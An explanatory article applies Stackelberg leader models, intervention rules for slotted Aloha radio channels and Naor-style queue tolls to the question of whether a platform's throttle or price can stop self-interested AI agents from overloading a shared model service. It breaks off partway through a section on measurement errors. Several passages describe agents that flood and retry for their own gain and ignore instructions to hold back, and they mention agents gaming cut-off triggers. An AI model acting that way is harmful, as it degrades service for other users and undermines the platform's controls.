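# Can a platform's committed throttle or price stop self-interested AI agents from collapsing a shared resource?

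## What is a Stackelberg leader, and what would one do for a shared AI service?

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a participant who first commits to a choice or a rule, knowing that the others, called followers, will see it and respond in their own interest. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described a market in which one firm moves before its rivals. Economists and engineers have since applied the idea to road tolls, electricity tariffs and wireless networks, where an authority can set the terms of use without being able to dictate what people do.

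The platform, meaning whoever runs a service that many AI agents share, is in a similar position. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal for its owner over many steps, calling tools and services. It plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). When agents with different owners depend on one service, each may do better by using more of it, and together they can slow it until it collapses, meaning that demand is high but little useful work gets done. Park and van der Schaar (2008) proved in *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* that, when radio transmitters share a channel, a manager who commits to a rule for punishing heavy use can make restraint an equilibrium among selfish users. The question is whether a platform can do the same to AI agents with a throttle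 or a price.

### The shared service

A model interface, through which programs send text to a language model and receive text back, is one example of a shared service with limited capacity. Other examples are a search tool and a queue for computing time. Each call to the model interface is a request, and providers measure the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Agents use a lot of both. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single session of a coding agent may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of requests, each of which depends on the answer to the last.

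Platforms ration this capacity with rate limits, caps on requests or tokens per unit of time. The cap usually applies to an account rather than a single agent. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, an organisation on the lowest standard tier may use up to 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. A counter tracks the remaining allowance, which falls with each request and refills continuously up to a maximum. When an organisation uses up its allowance, the platform refuses further requests with a 429 error, which often includes the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

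A cap on each account does not cap total usage. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and returns a separate error code, 529, when the service is at capacity across all users, regardless of the caller's quota. OpenAI makes the same distinction with different codes. It also rejects requests from customers who are within both their caps if their traffic has grown too fast. Its rule of thumb is that customers sending more than a million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

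When a service refuses an agent's request, the agent usually retries by sending the same request again. *Claude API errors* explains that Anthropic's software kit for developers retries twice by default. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, retries up to ten times with growing delays. Retrying is sensible for the agent because most refusals are temporary, but it adds load to the service, and that load can multiply. If an application makes six attempts and its software kit turns each one into three requests, it may send 18 requests for one piece of work. OpenAI warns developers about such nested loops and counts failed requests towards the customer's limit.

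Every request the platform admits adds a little to everyone else's wait. Economists use the term "congestion externality" for a delay or loss that one user imposes on others but does not bear. Agents' owners pay by the token, but a flat price per token cannot reflect this externality, as the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Two requests of the same length can impose very different waits, depending on when they arrive and whether they come in a burst.

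### Two agents and a fee

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a service. Each can use it moderately or flood it by sending all its requests at once and retrying immediately. The numbers below are payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to an agent or its owner, with A's listed first.

| | B is moderate | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A is moderate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

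An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Flooding is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Both agents therefore flood, and each gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

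An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Mutual flooding is the only one of the four outcomes that fails this test, because mutual moderation would give both agents a higher payoff of 3. The two lopsided outcomes pass, but Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma.

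Owners could tell their agents to spare the shared resource. Reid and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because an organisation whose agents do so soon loses out to organisations whose agents do not. In simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), warnings in the agents' instructions often failed to stop them from exploiting each other when doing so still benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. If instructions are unreliable, preventing overuse requires changing the agents' payoffs.

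If the platform moves first, it can announce a fee for flooding, in the same units as the payoffs. The fee has to exceed an agent's gain from flooding, which is 2 when the other agent is moderate (5 instead of 3) and 1 when the other agent floods (1 instead of 0). Any fee above 2 therefore makes moderation the dominant strategy. The table gives a flooding agent's payoff after the fee. The last row is for an agent whose gain from flooding is ten times as large.

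| Agent and fee | Payoff if it floods while the other is moderate (moderation pays 3) | Payoff if it floods while the other floods (moderation pays 0) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no fee | 5 | 1 | Floods |
| Ordinary agent, fee of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Depends on the other |
| Ordinary agent, fee of 3 | 2 | −2 | Holds back |
| Agent with tenfold gain, fee of 3 | 20 | 7 | Floods |

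With a fee of 3 for flooding, both agents hold back and get 3 each, and the platform collects nothing. A fee of 1.5 is too low, because an agent that floods while the other holds back still keeps 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by holding back too. Mutual moderation is therefore not an equilibrium, and the likely result is that one agent floods while the other holds back and gets nothing.

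Now suppose A's owner has an urgent job, so A gains ten times as much from flooding as before. Flooding now gives A 20 more than moderation if B is moderate, and 10 more if B floods. The fee of 3 no longer stops A. It still stops B, whose payoffs have not changed, so the fee restrains only the agent with less to gain from flooding, and B ends up with nothing. To stop A, the platform would need a fee above 20, but it sees only requests, not payoffs, and the two agents may look identical from outside.

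In this game, a fee of 1,000 would stop the flooding at no cost, because no agent would ever pay it. Real platforms can't separate flooding from honest heavy work as easily, so the fee would fall on both. It's also unclear whether the platform should want A to stop. When only A floods, the service produces 23 units of value, compared with 6 when both agents hold back. (The 23 is before the fee, which only moves value from A to the platform.) A platform that cares about total value would let A flood, but it would stop A if its goal were to keep B served.

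### A single action or a rule

The fee works because it depends on what the agent does. If the platform charged both agents 3 regardless of their behavior, every number in the first table would fall by 3, and flooding would still beat moderation by 2 or by 1. Halving the speed of the service for everyone would also fail, because flooding would still come out ahead (2.5 against 1.5, and 0.5 against 0). Park and van der Schaar make this point about the radio channel, where a manager who fixes one level of interference in advance only makes the channel worse.

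Theorists accordingly separate two kinds of leader. In an ordinary Stackelberg game the leader commits to a single action. In a reverse Stackelberg game, as Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, explain, it commits to a policy that turns the followers' actions into payments. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) gives a compact definition for one follower. Write v for the leader's decision and y for the follower's. The leader picks the pair (v*, y*) that it would choose if it controlled both decisions, and then looks for a rule γ with two properties:

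- y* is the follower's best choice when it expects the leader to respond with γ(y);
- γ(y*) = v*, so that the rule delivers the leader's own half of the desired pair.

In the flooding game, v is the fee and y is the agent's choice. The platform wants the agent to choose moderation and pay no fee, and the rule "0 for moderation, 3 for flooding" meets both conditions for an ordinary agent. With several followers, the desired choices must form a Nash equilibrium under the rule.

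The line between a leader that posts a number and one that posts a rule is blurry. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) models a language-model platform as an ordinary leader that posts one price per unit of computing, and proves that, under some technical conditions, raising the price never increases congestion. The price is a single number, but the bill is that price times the amount used, so it can also be called a simple rule. Vasileiou and colleagues study similar linear rules. The label matters less to the agents than whether their own use changes what they pay or suffer.

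A platform can discourage use with a price, which is a charge in money or credits for each unit of use, or with a throttle, which slows, degrades or refuses service, usually depending on how much an agent uses. Wireless researchers call a throttle whose strength depends on observed behaviour an intervention rule. If an agent floods alone, a fee of 2.5 cuts its payoff from 5 to 2.5, and so does a throttle that destroys half the value of its service. Either makes moderation the better choice, but only the fee gives the platform what the agent loses. If the other agent is also flooding, the fee cuts the payoff from flooding from 1 to −1.5, which is worse than the 0 from moderating, while the throttle cuts it only to 0.5. Mutual flooding therefore remains a second equilibrium under this throttle, alongside mutual restraint.

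### What the leader needs

Whichever it uses, the platform needs to observe use, to know something about payoffs, and to be believed.

The platform can observe every request, since each one passes through its own machines. But it identifies requests by account, and it does not automatically know how many agents use an account or how many accounts belong to one owner.

Payoffs are harder. A fee that works has to exceed 2 for one agent and 20 for another, and Park and van der Schaar note that pricing requires knowing users' benefits and costs, which are often private. Vasileiou and colleagues observe that an authority that knew the agents' costs could use payments to bring about the best outcome for the group as a whole, but they assume it does not know them.

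The fee must be credible because, when it works, no agent floods and nobody pays it. Agents hold back only because they, or the owners who configure them, expect to be charged if they flood. If A's owner expects the platform to waive the fee for a large customer, A faces the payoffs in the first table again and floods.

For the same reason, the followers have to know the rule. This is in tension with advice from Reid and colleagues, who recommend automatic cut-offs that slow or pause agents when total use passes a threshold, but want the trigger conditions kept secret so that agents cannot game them. A secret trigger can protect a service once a flood of requests has begun, but it is much less useful as a deterrent, because an agent cannot adjust its behaviour to a threshold that neither it nor its owner knows.

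## How does a committed rule stop selfish transmitters from jamming a channel?

The fee in the flooding game had to restrain two agents with two choices each. Park and van der Schaar study a harder problem, in which any number of users each choose how heavily to use a radio channel and the manager cannot charge them. The manager can only intervene by transmitting as well, which spoils everyone's transmissions.

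### The contention game

Each user in this model is a transmitter paired with a receiver. Time runs in slots, and in every slot each user has a packet (a small block of data) ready to send. If a single user sends, its packet gets through, but packets sent in the same slot collide and all fail. Engineers call this way of sharing a channel slotted Aloha.

User i makes one decision, the probability pᵢ with which it sends in every slot. It succeeds when it sends and all the others wait, so its average payoff per slot is

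uᵢ = kᵢ × pᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ),

where the product runs over all the other users j, and kᵢ is a positive number that measures what a delivered packet is worth to user i.

Without a manager, if the other users' choices stay fixed, the product is a constant, Q, and user i's payoff is kᵢQpᵢ. When Q is positive, this payoff is highest at pᵢ = 1. When Q is zero, because another user sends in every slot, user i gets nothing whatever it does. Always sending is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better.

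A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when at least one user always sends (p = 1). If nobody always sends, every user faces a positive Q and could gain by sending more. If at least one user always sends, that user is already making a best choice, and the others cannot gain by changing because they get nothing whatever they do.

Some of these equilibria avoid collapse. If one user always sends and the rest stay silent, every slot carries a packet, which is efficient, but the other users get nothing through. Park and van der Schaar consider the most likely equilibrium to be the one in which every user always sends, because always sending is weakly dominant for each of them. Every slot then contains a collision, and no packet gets through.

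### What a fair share is worth

The manager needs a target, and the paper's main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the users' payoffs. Theorists use it to predict what people would agree on if they could negotiate. The product of payoffs contains each user's probability once as pᵢ and n − 1 times as (1 − pᵢ), so the manager can maximise pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ for each user separately. The maximum is where 1/pᵢ = (n − 1)/(1 − pᵢ), which gives pᵢ = 1/n. The values kᵢ only scale the product, so the manager can find this target without knowing them.

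If each of n users sends in a slot with probability 1/n, the share of slots that deliver a packet is n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. That share is 0.444 for three users, 0.422 for four, 0.387 for ten and 0.370 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as n grows. With a hundred users who all follow this rule, about 37% of slots succeed, 37% stay empty and 26% are collisions.

This ceiling comes from the assumption that each user keeps to one sending probability. Two users who took turns would each succeed in half the slots, while two who each send at random half the time each succeed in a quarter. A rule that punishes heavy use can raise the channel's output from zero to about 37%, but it doesn't recover what is lost by sending at random instead of taking turns.

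Equal shares also don't account for differences in value. Park and van der Schaar compare three sets of targets for ten users whose packets are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The total value delivered per slot is 2.80 if targets are proportional to value, 2.13 if they are equal, and 1.38 if they give every user the same payoff. The manager can enforce any of the three, but needs to know the packet values to calculate the proportional and equal-payoff targets.

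### A rule that responds to use

If the manager jams the channel by transmitting with probability p₀, every user's payoff is multiplied by (1 − p₀). A constant p₀ below 1 fails for the same reason as a fee charged regardless of behaviour. User i's payoff still rises linearly with its own transmission probability, only less steeply, so always sending is still weakly dominant.

So p₀ has to depend on what the users do. In the paper's order of events, the manager sets a rule, the users choose their probabilities knowing the rule, and the manager observes those probabilities and jams as the rule prescribes. Write tᵢ for user i's target. The rule is

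p₀ = p₁/t₁ + p₂/t₂ + … + pₙ/tₙ − n, trimmed to lie between 0 and 1.

A user on target contributes a ratio of 1. If everyone is on target, the ratios sum to n and the manager does not jam. A user who sends 20% more than its target adds 0.2 to the jamming probability.

To see that the target is an equilibrium, suppose that all the others are on target, and write x for user i's own ratio pᵢ/tᵢ. The jamming probability is then x − 1, trimmed, and user i's payoff is proportional to

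- x, if x is at most 1, because there is no jamming;
- x(2 − x), if x is between 1 and 2;
- 0, if x is 2 or more, because the manager jams every slot.

The payoff rises to 1 as x approaches 1 from below. Above that point it equals 1 − (x − 1)², which is less than 1, so the best choice is x = 1, the target. For example, a user who sends 20% more often than the target loses 20% of its slots to jamming, which lowers its payoff to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The same argument applies to every user, so the target is a Nash equilibrium under the rule, and in that equilibrium the manager never has to jam.

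The table shows this for four users who each value a packet at 1 and have a target of 0.25. Three stay on target, and the fourth chooses how often to send.

| The fourth user's sending probability | Jamming probability | Its payoff without the rule | Its payoff with the rule | Payoff of each of the other three with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.113 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
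| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.422 | 0 | 0 |

The proof works for any targets strictly between 0 and 1, even if they differ between users. The manager can therefore make an equilibrium of any outcome that users could reach by sending independently and in which each user gets something. A single jammer that hits everyone equally is enough, because it can react more sharply to some users' sending than to others'. A user with a target of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the jamming probability for each extra percentage point of sending, while a user with a target of 0.5 adds only 0.02.

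The last column of the table shows a drawback. When the fourth user sends at 0.30, it loses 4% of its payoff, while each compliant user loses 25%, partly from extra collisions and partly from the manager's jamming. This does not weaken the deterrent, because the offender compares only its own payoffs. But if a user is stubborn or makes a mistake, the others bear most of the loss.

A harsher rule would jam every slot as soon as anyone strayed from the target. Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*, prove that if the manager observes behaviour perfectly, this maximum punishment can sustain any outcome that another rule can. But one slip by a user, or one false reading by the manager, shuts down the channel. The graduated rule gives users the same incentive, and such errors do less damage under it.

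### Bad equilibria that survive

The proof shows that no user gains by being the only one to deviate from the target, but it doesn't show that users will reach the target. If all four users send at 0.5, each ratio is 2, the ratios add up to 8, and the manager jams every slot. If one user then stops sending, the other three ratios still add up to 6, which is 2 more than n, so the manager keeps jamming every slot. No user can reopen the channel alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, and everyone gets zero.

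Users are stuck in this way whenever, for each user, the other users' ratios add up to n + 1 or more. With four users who all send equally often, that takes a sending probability of about 0.42, two-thirds above the target. The margin shrinks quickly as the group grows. With a hundred users, the condition holds once everybody sends about 2.02% more than the target, because 99 × 1.0202 is about 101. A small shared error, such as a slightly wrong estimate of the target, would be enough to put a large group in an equilibrium where nothing gets through.

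Some of the original equilibria also remain. If two or more users always send, every user still gets zero whatever it does. Park and van der Schaar state that any situation in which at least one user always sends remains an equilibrium, which is slightly too strong. A lone user who always sends while the other three stay at 0.25 gets nothing, and could get 0.105 by returning to the target. But if the other three are silent, the situation is an equilibrium. Their ratios are 0 and the sender's ratio is 4, so the sum is exactly n, and the manager does not jam because the rule depends only on total use. The sender gets a packet through in every slot, and the others cannot gain by sending because they would only collide with it.

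The paper argues that users who understand the game will tend to choose the target, because the equilibria with constant jamming are worse for everyone. This argument does not cover the hog, who prefers its own equilibrium to the fair one. In the 2010 paper, Park and van der Schaar assume in their definitions that when a rule has several equilibria, users settle on the one the manager likes best. They add that a cautious manager might instead choose the rule whose worst equilibrium is least bad.

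Users stay stuck in the bad equilibria because a user who cuts back sees no reduction in jamming. To free them, the 2008 paper has the manager temporarily raise the threshold in the rule, so that jamming starts at a higher level of total use. The manager replaces the n that the rule subtracts with 1 plus the sum of every user's latest ratio except the heaviest user's.

When all four users send at 0.5, the new threshold is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. Each user expects the others' ratios to total 6 again, so it faces a jamming probability of its own ratio minus 1, just as it would if the others were on target. Its best response is to send at 0.25. All four do so at once, and the threshold is back to 4 in the next round.

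Users take longer to reach the target if they start out unequal. Say they send at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The first threshold is 6.6, and the heaviest user goes to its target of 0.25 in one round. The others drop too far, to 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2. Each of those three then halves its distance from the target every round, so the lightest user goes from 0.15 to 0.2, then to 0.225.

The proof assumes that users play the game repeatedly, and that each expects the others to repeat their last choice and responds in its own immediate interest. It also requires each user's overuse ratio to be either within 2 of the heaviest user's or no higher than 1. The most important assumption is that users are short-sighted. While the threshold is at 7, a user who foresees that the other three will drop to 0.25 can send in every slot without triggering any jamming, since 4 + 3 − 7 = 0. It earns 0.422 in that round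 instead of 0.105. The gain lasts only one round, but if the manager had to repeat the procedure, users would learn to wait for it.

### Punishing only the offender

Most of these difficulties come from punishing everyone for the group's total. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) analyses a manager that can punish users individually. When a packet arrives, the receiver sends back a short acknowledgement. The manager's device identifies whose packet it was and can jam that user's acknowledgement alone, so that the transmission counts as a failure. It jams user i's acknowledgements with probability r(pᵢ − tᵢ), again limited to between 0 and 1, where r is the slope of the punishment. This probability does not depend on the other users' behaviour.

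When user i sends more than its target, its throughput is now pᵢ × (1 − r(pᵢ − tᵢ)) × ∏(1 − pⱼ). The other users affect only the last factor, which scales all of user i's options equally, so user i's best choice no longer depends on them. At the target, the benefit of sending slightly more is proportional to 1 − r·tᵢ. User i therefore gains nothing by exceeding the target exactly when the slope r is at least 1/tᵢ, the same slope as in the collective rule. With a target of 0.25, the slope must be at least 4. With a slope of 2, user i's best choice would be 0.375.

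Canzian and colleagues thus prove a stronger result, that complying is weakly dominant if the slope is steep enough. This means complying is a best choice whatever the others do. The only other equilibria are those in which at least two users send in every slot, so that nobody's choice makes any difference. In the example with all four users at 0.5, a user who goes back to 0.25 still gets nothing under the collective rule, but immediately gets 0.25 × 0.5³, about 0.03, under the individual rule. The hog's equilibrium also disappears, because the device destroys all the hog's acknowledgements however little the others send. Bystanders do better too. When one user sends at 0.3, each of the other three gets 0.098 instead of 0.079, and the remaining loss comes only from extra collisions.

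The collective rule has one advantage when some users have nothing to send, a case neither model includes. Suppose a hundred users each have a target of 0.01 but only five are active. Under the collective rule, the five can each send at 0.2 before the manager starts jamming, and this is an equilibrium among them. About 41% of slots then carry a packet. Under the individual rule with the same targets, each of the five stays at 0.01, and fewer than 5% of slots carry a packet. A manager who punishes users individually therefore has to keep changing the targets as users come and go, or most of the channel will go unused.

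An online service that processes each account's requests separately can slow one account without slowing the rest, so it is more like Canzian and colleagues' device than like the radio jammer.

### What the manager and the users have to observe

For both rules, the manager must know each user i's sending probability, pᵢ. Park and van der Schaar show how to estimate it from channel activity. The share of slots in which user i succeeds, divided by the share that are empty, equals pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). If user i succeeds in 10.5% of slots and 31.6% are empty, the ratio is one-third, so pᵢ is 0.25.

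A coarser measurement limits the targets the manager can choose. Suppose the manager can tell only which of m equal bands a user's probability falls into. Users then raise their probability to the top of their band, since sending more within it brings no extra penalty, and the manager can aim only for multiples of 1/m. The loss is mild. With four users and five bands, the manager cannot target 0.25, but a target of 0.2 fills 41% of slots, compared with 42% at 0.25.

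If the manager sees only how often the channel is empty, it cannot tell users apart and must give them all the same target, but it can still deter them from straying. Park and van der Schaar construct a rule that depends only on the share of empty slots and, when a single user strays from the target, jams with the same probability as the original rule. When one of four users raises its transmission probability from 0.25 to 0.3, the share of empty slots falls from 31.6% to 29.5%, and the manager jams a fifth of the time. These results all assume exact measurements. With noisy measurements, the manager must sometimes jam even when everyone complies, which affects the choice between a throttle and a price.

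Measuring also takes time, during which a heavy user goes unpunished. Park and van der Schaar, in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, examine this delay with five users, each of whom sends with probability 0.2 or 0.8 in every slot of a 100-slot session. The manager counts empty slots during the first part of the session, then sets a level of jamming for the rest. About 33% of slots are empty if everyone complies by sending at 0.2, and about 8% if one user sends at 0.8. The best rule is to jam fully if the count is below a cut-off and not at all if it is above.

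No rule works if the manager observes for only one slot, which gives too little evidence, or for 21 slots or more, which delays punishment too long. A user who sends at 0.8 while the others comply earns four times as much per slot as it would by complying, so it would earn as much in 25 unpunished slots as in 100 slots of compliance. Observation would therefore have to be shorter than 25 slots even if the manager were certain to catch the user. The actual limit is lower because the manager sometimes misses offenders and sometimes jams compliant users. The best length is 18 slots, which gives a total throughput of 0.37, compared with 0.41 if the manager could see everything at once.

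Users also need information, but less than in the 2008 model, where they know the rule and one another's choices. A user that knows the form of the rule and its own target, and notices that the manager is not jamming, can infer that the others are complying and that it should too. Users can know the rule from a standard protocol, an announcement by the manager, or experience. Learning from experience is slow. A user that observes only its overall chance of success has to guess how the jamming would change if it sent more or less. If its guess is right for small changes, the target remains an equilibrium, but it has to experiment to guess right, and experimenting reduces throughput. If guesses can be arbitrary, any set of sending probabilities can be an equilibrium, since each user may believe that every alternative would be worse.

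### Leaders who only move first

More often in this literature, the leader commits to a single action rather than a rule. Ma, Misra and Rubenstein (2009), in *An Analysis of Generalized Slotted-Aloha Protocols*, study such a leader, itself one of the selfish users. Two nodes share a channel, and each chooses one probability of sending after a success and another after a failure. Each also has a budget that limits the share of slots in which it may send, which might reflect its battery. The leader chooses its probabilities first, anticipating that the follower will respond in its own interest.

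The outcome depends on the budget, which is the same for both nodes. Below one-third of slots, the nodes compete little and use their full budgets, so a bigger budget means more throughput. Near one-third, they behave almost as cooperative nodes would and together fill close to two-thirds of the slots. Cooperative nodes can exceed the 37% ceiling in this model because a node that gets through may keep the channel for a while. Their total stays above one-half however many nodes there are, but each has to wait longer for its turn. Between one-third and two-thirds, both nodes still use their full budgets and do equally well, but a bigger budget leaves both worse off. Above two-thirds, the leader gains at the follower's expense.

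The leader always resends immediately after a collision. The follower can then get through only when the leader pauses after a success, and each collision the follower causes sets off another run of transmissions by the leader. The follower therefore transmits less than its budget allows. In Ma and colleagues' example for this range, the aggressive node fills 36% of the slots and the restrained one 12%. Two restrained nodes would get 25% each, and two aggressive ones would get nothing. Park and van der Schaar classify this leader as one that only acts first, but resending after a collision works much like a threat. It restrains the follower for the leader's benefit, as one would expect from a selfish leader.

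Ma and colleagues also describe a punishment that needs no manager. In a network where no node keeps the channel for more than eight slots on average, at least 42 out of 43 of a compliant node's transmissions should succeed. A lower rate probably means that another node is taking more than its share. The compliant nodes then send more often, enough to push the greedy node's throughput below its fair share. A selfish node that expects this response does better by complying. However, the compliant nodes have to detect the violation themselves and accept the extra collisions.

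Sabir, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2009), in *A hierarchical slotted aloha game*, model selfish transmitters and find that overall performance improves when some move first and others follow. Compared with the equilibrium without leaders, the followers may do slightly worse when there are few users, but they do better when the load is average or heavy.

The best-known case comes from routing. In a 1997 paper that Park and van der Schaar use as a contrast, Korilis, Lazar and Orda gave the leader control over part of a network's traffic. The leader routes its share first, and the selfish users then choose routes for the rest. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose traffic can take either of two links. The delay is always 1 on the first link and equals the fraction of all traffic using it on the second. Selfish users all take the second link, because its delay is never more than 1, so everyone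 has a delay of 1. An even split would reduce the average delay to 0.75.

A leader that controls half the traffic can produce that split by sending all of its own traffic over the first link. The selfish half then takes the second link and has a delay of 0.5. The leader doesn't need to monitor or threaten anyone, but its own traffic has the longer delay. If it controls only a quarter of the traffic, the average delay is about 0.81.

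The radio manager cannot do the same because it has no useful traffic to move out of the way. Anything it transmits takes up slots that others could have used.

### What the model assumes

Park and van der Schaar's proofs rest on the following assumptions:

- The same users share the channel for the whole session.
- Their slots are synchronised, and each packet fits into one slot.
- Every user has a packet to send in every slot, so demand is constant and never runs out.
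- Each user keeps the same sending probability throughout the session. It cannot take turns, adapt or retreat after a collision.
- Sending costs nothing.
- Users act separately. (A single transmitter that controls several users could coordinate them.)
- Users know the rule, and the manager observes what they do soon enough that the delay hardly matters.
- The manager applies the rule as announced and gains nothing from its own transmissions.

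The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that transmission is free. If each attempt costs a tenth of what a delivered packet is worth, always sending is no longer weakly dominant, because a user who knows that somebody else always sends would save money by staying silent. With four users, there is an equilibrium in which each sends about 54% of the time and packets get through in 21% of slots, half of what the fair target would deliver. The users are no better off than if the channel had collapsed, because the cost of their failed attempts cancels their gains from the successful ones, leaving each with a net payoff of zero.

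## When does a price do better than a throttle?

The radio manager cannot charge anybody, so it has to threaten to spoil the channel. A platform that sells AI services already bills its customers, so it can use a price, a throttle or both. In the simplest models the two work equally well. In more complex models, the better choice depends mostly on who receives the money and on what the platform doesn't know.

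### A toll on joining a queue

The standard argument for a price comes from *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969). In its model, customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them in order of arrival at an average rate μ. Each customer gains R from the service and loses C for every unit of time in the system. New arrivals see how many others are there, then either join or leave for good.

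A customer who finds i others in the system expects to stay for (i + 1)/μ, because each job, including the customer's own, takes 1/μ on average. The customer joins if R is at least the expected cost of that stay, C(i + 1)/μ. Customers therefore keep joining until the system holds n of them, where n is the largest whole number that does not exceed Rμ/C.

Suppose a finished job is worth $6.50, waiting costs $1 a minute, a job takes one minute on average, and one customer arrives per minute on average. Customers then join if five or fewer are ahead of them, so the system holds up to six.

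That is too many, because customers who join do not consider the people who come after them. They delay nobody already in the queue, but they may delay later arrivals. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, show that the best limit for the customers as a group is the largest n for which

n + (n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹ ≤ Rμ/C,

where ρ = λ/μ. A customer who thinks only of itself compares just the leading n with Rμ/C. The remaining terms reflect later arrivals, and they shrink to nothing when arrivals are rare. In the example ρ is 1, so the left side is 1 + 2 + … + n. That is 6 for three customers and 10 for four, so the best limit is three.

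A $3 toll on joining produces this limit. A customer with two others ahead still gains 50 cents (6.50 − 3 − 3), while one with three ahead would lose 50 cents and so leaves. Any toll above $2.50 and up to $3.50 has the same effect.

| | No toll | Toll of $3 | Toll of $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers in the system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Average time in the system (minutes) | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
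| Total gain per minute, including toll revenue | $2.57 | $3.38 | $3.33 |
| Customers' own gain per minute, after the toll | $2.57 | $1.13 | $0.33 |

The $3 toll raises the total gain by almost a third, but it leaves customers worse off than no toll unless they get the money back. A collector seeking only revenue would charge $4.50, and Naor proves that the revenue-maximising toll is in general too high to maximise the total gain.

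Naor also points out that capping the length of the queue works as well as the toll. In the example, turning customers away once three are in the system gives the same total gain of $3.38, and the customers keep all of it. The cap matches the toll because every job has the same value, so it doesn't matter who gets turned away. If values differ, a cap admits whoever comes first, while under a toll the customers with the least to gain leave first.

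Hassin and Haviv describe another way to reach the right limit without money. The server always takes the newest arrival, interrupting whatever it was doing. The customer at the back then delays nobody by staying, because all future arrivals go ahead. Its decision affects only itself, so it gives up exactly when that is best for the group. However, a customer can cheat by leaving and coming back as a new arrival, which an AI agent can do just by cancelling a request and sending it again.

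In all these cases, the correct charge is the harm a user does to everybody else. In Hassin and Haviv's simple version, the delay from each unit of use costs every user the same amount. If four users share a service and the delay from one unit costs each of them one cent, the user responsible already bears one cent, so the price should be the other three cents.

### Charging for the shared channel

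Canzian and colleagues compare a price with their individual throttle on the radio channel. In their model, user i's payoff is θᵢ times the natural logarithm of its throughput, where θᵢ is the weight the user puts on throughput. The logarithm makes an extra packet worth more to a user who gets few packets through. Each user also pays a unit price c times its sending probability p.

The part of the payoff that a user controls is θ ln p − cp. Its slope, θ/p − c, is zero at p = θ/c, so each user sends with that probability whatever the others do, and its bill is c × θ/c = θ. Raising the price c reduces sending but leaves the bill at θ, so the platform can choose c purely for its effect on traffic. The users' combined payoff is highest when each sends with probability equal to its share of the total weight, θᵢ/Σθ, so the best price is Σθ for every user.

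With four users who each have θ = 1, the price is 4, each user sends with probability 0.25, and each pays 1.

This smooth response depends on the logarithm. If payoffs rise in proportion to throughput, as in Park and van der Schaar's model, a user gains p × (kQ − c). Here Q is the probability that the others leave the channel free, and kQ is the value of sending. The user sends in every slot if kQ exceeds c and never sends if kQ is below c, so a constant price per unit of use cannot hold p at 0.25.

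When the platform observes use perfectly, Canzian and colleagues rank the throttle above the price. Both lead the four users to send at 0.25, and both give each of them a throughput of 0.105, whose logarithm is −2.25. Under the throttle nobody exceeds the target, so the platform never carries out its threat and the four payoffs add up to −9. Under the price everybody pays all the time, which brings the sum down to −13. (The sums are negative because throughput is below 1, and only the difference matters.)

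The difference of 4 equals what the users pay. It arises because Canzian and colleagues count payments as a loss, whereas Naor includes the toll revenue in the total. If the total includes the platform's revenue, or if the platform returns that revenue to the users, the price and the throttle do equally well.

A refund must not depend on the user's own use. If the platform splits the revenue equally among the four users, each gets back a quarter of its own payment, so the effective price is 3 instead of 4 and every user sends at one-third. A fixed refund of 1 for each user avoids this.

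This ranking leaves out one advantage of the price. Under the individual throttle, users can still get stuck when two or more of them always send. The price gives them a reason to stop because they pay even when they send in vain.

Canzian and colleagues also list practical drawbacks of charging. The designer has to know how payments affect users' payoffs and needs a secure way to collect the money. Users may also find ways to avoid paying, whereas they cannot avoid a throttle while they use the channel. Collecting money is a smaller problem for a platform that already bills by the token.

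### When the platform measures use with errors

Canzian and colleagues then add noise to the platform's estimate of a user's sending probability. The estimate is the true value plus a random error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. The outcome depends on who knows about the errors.

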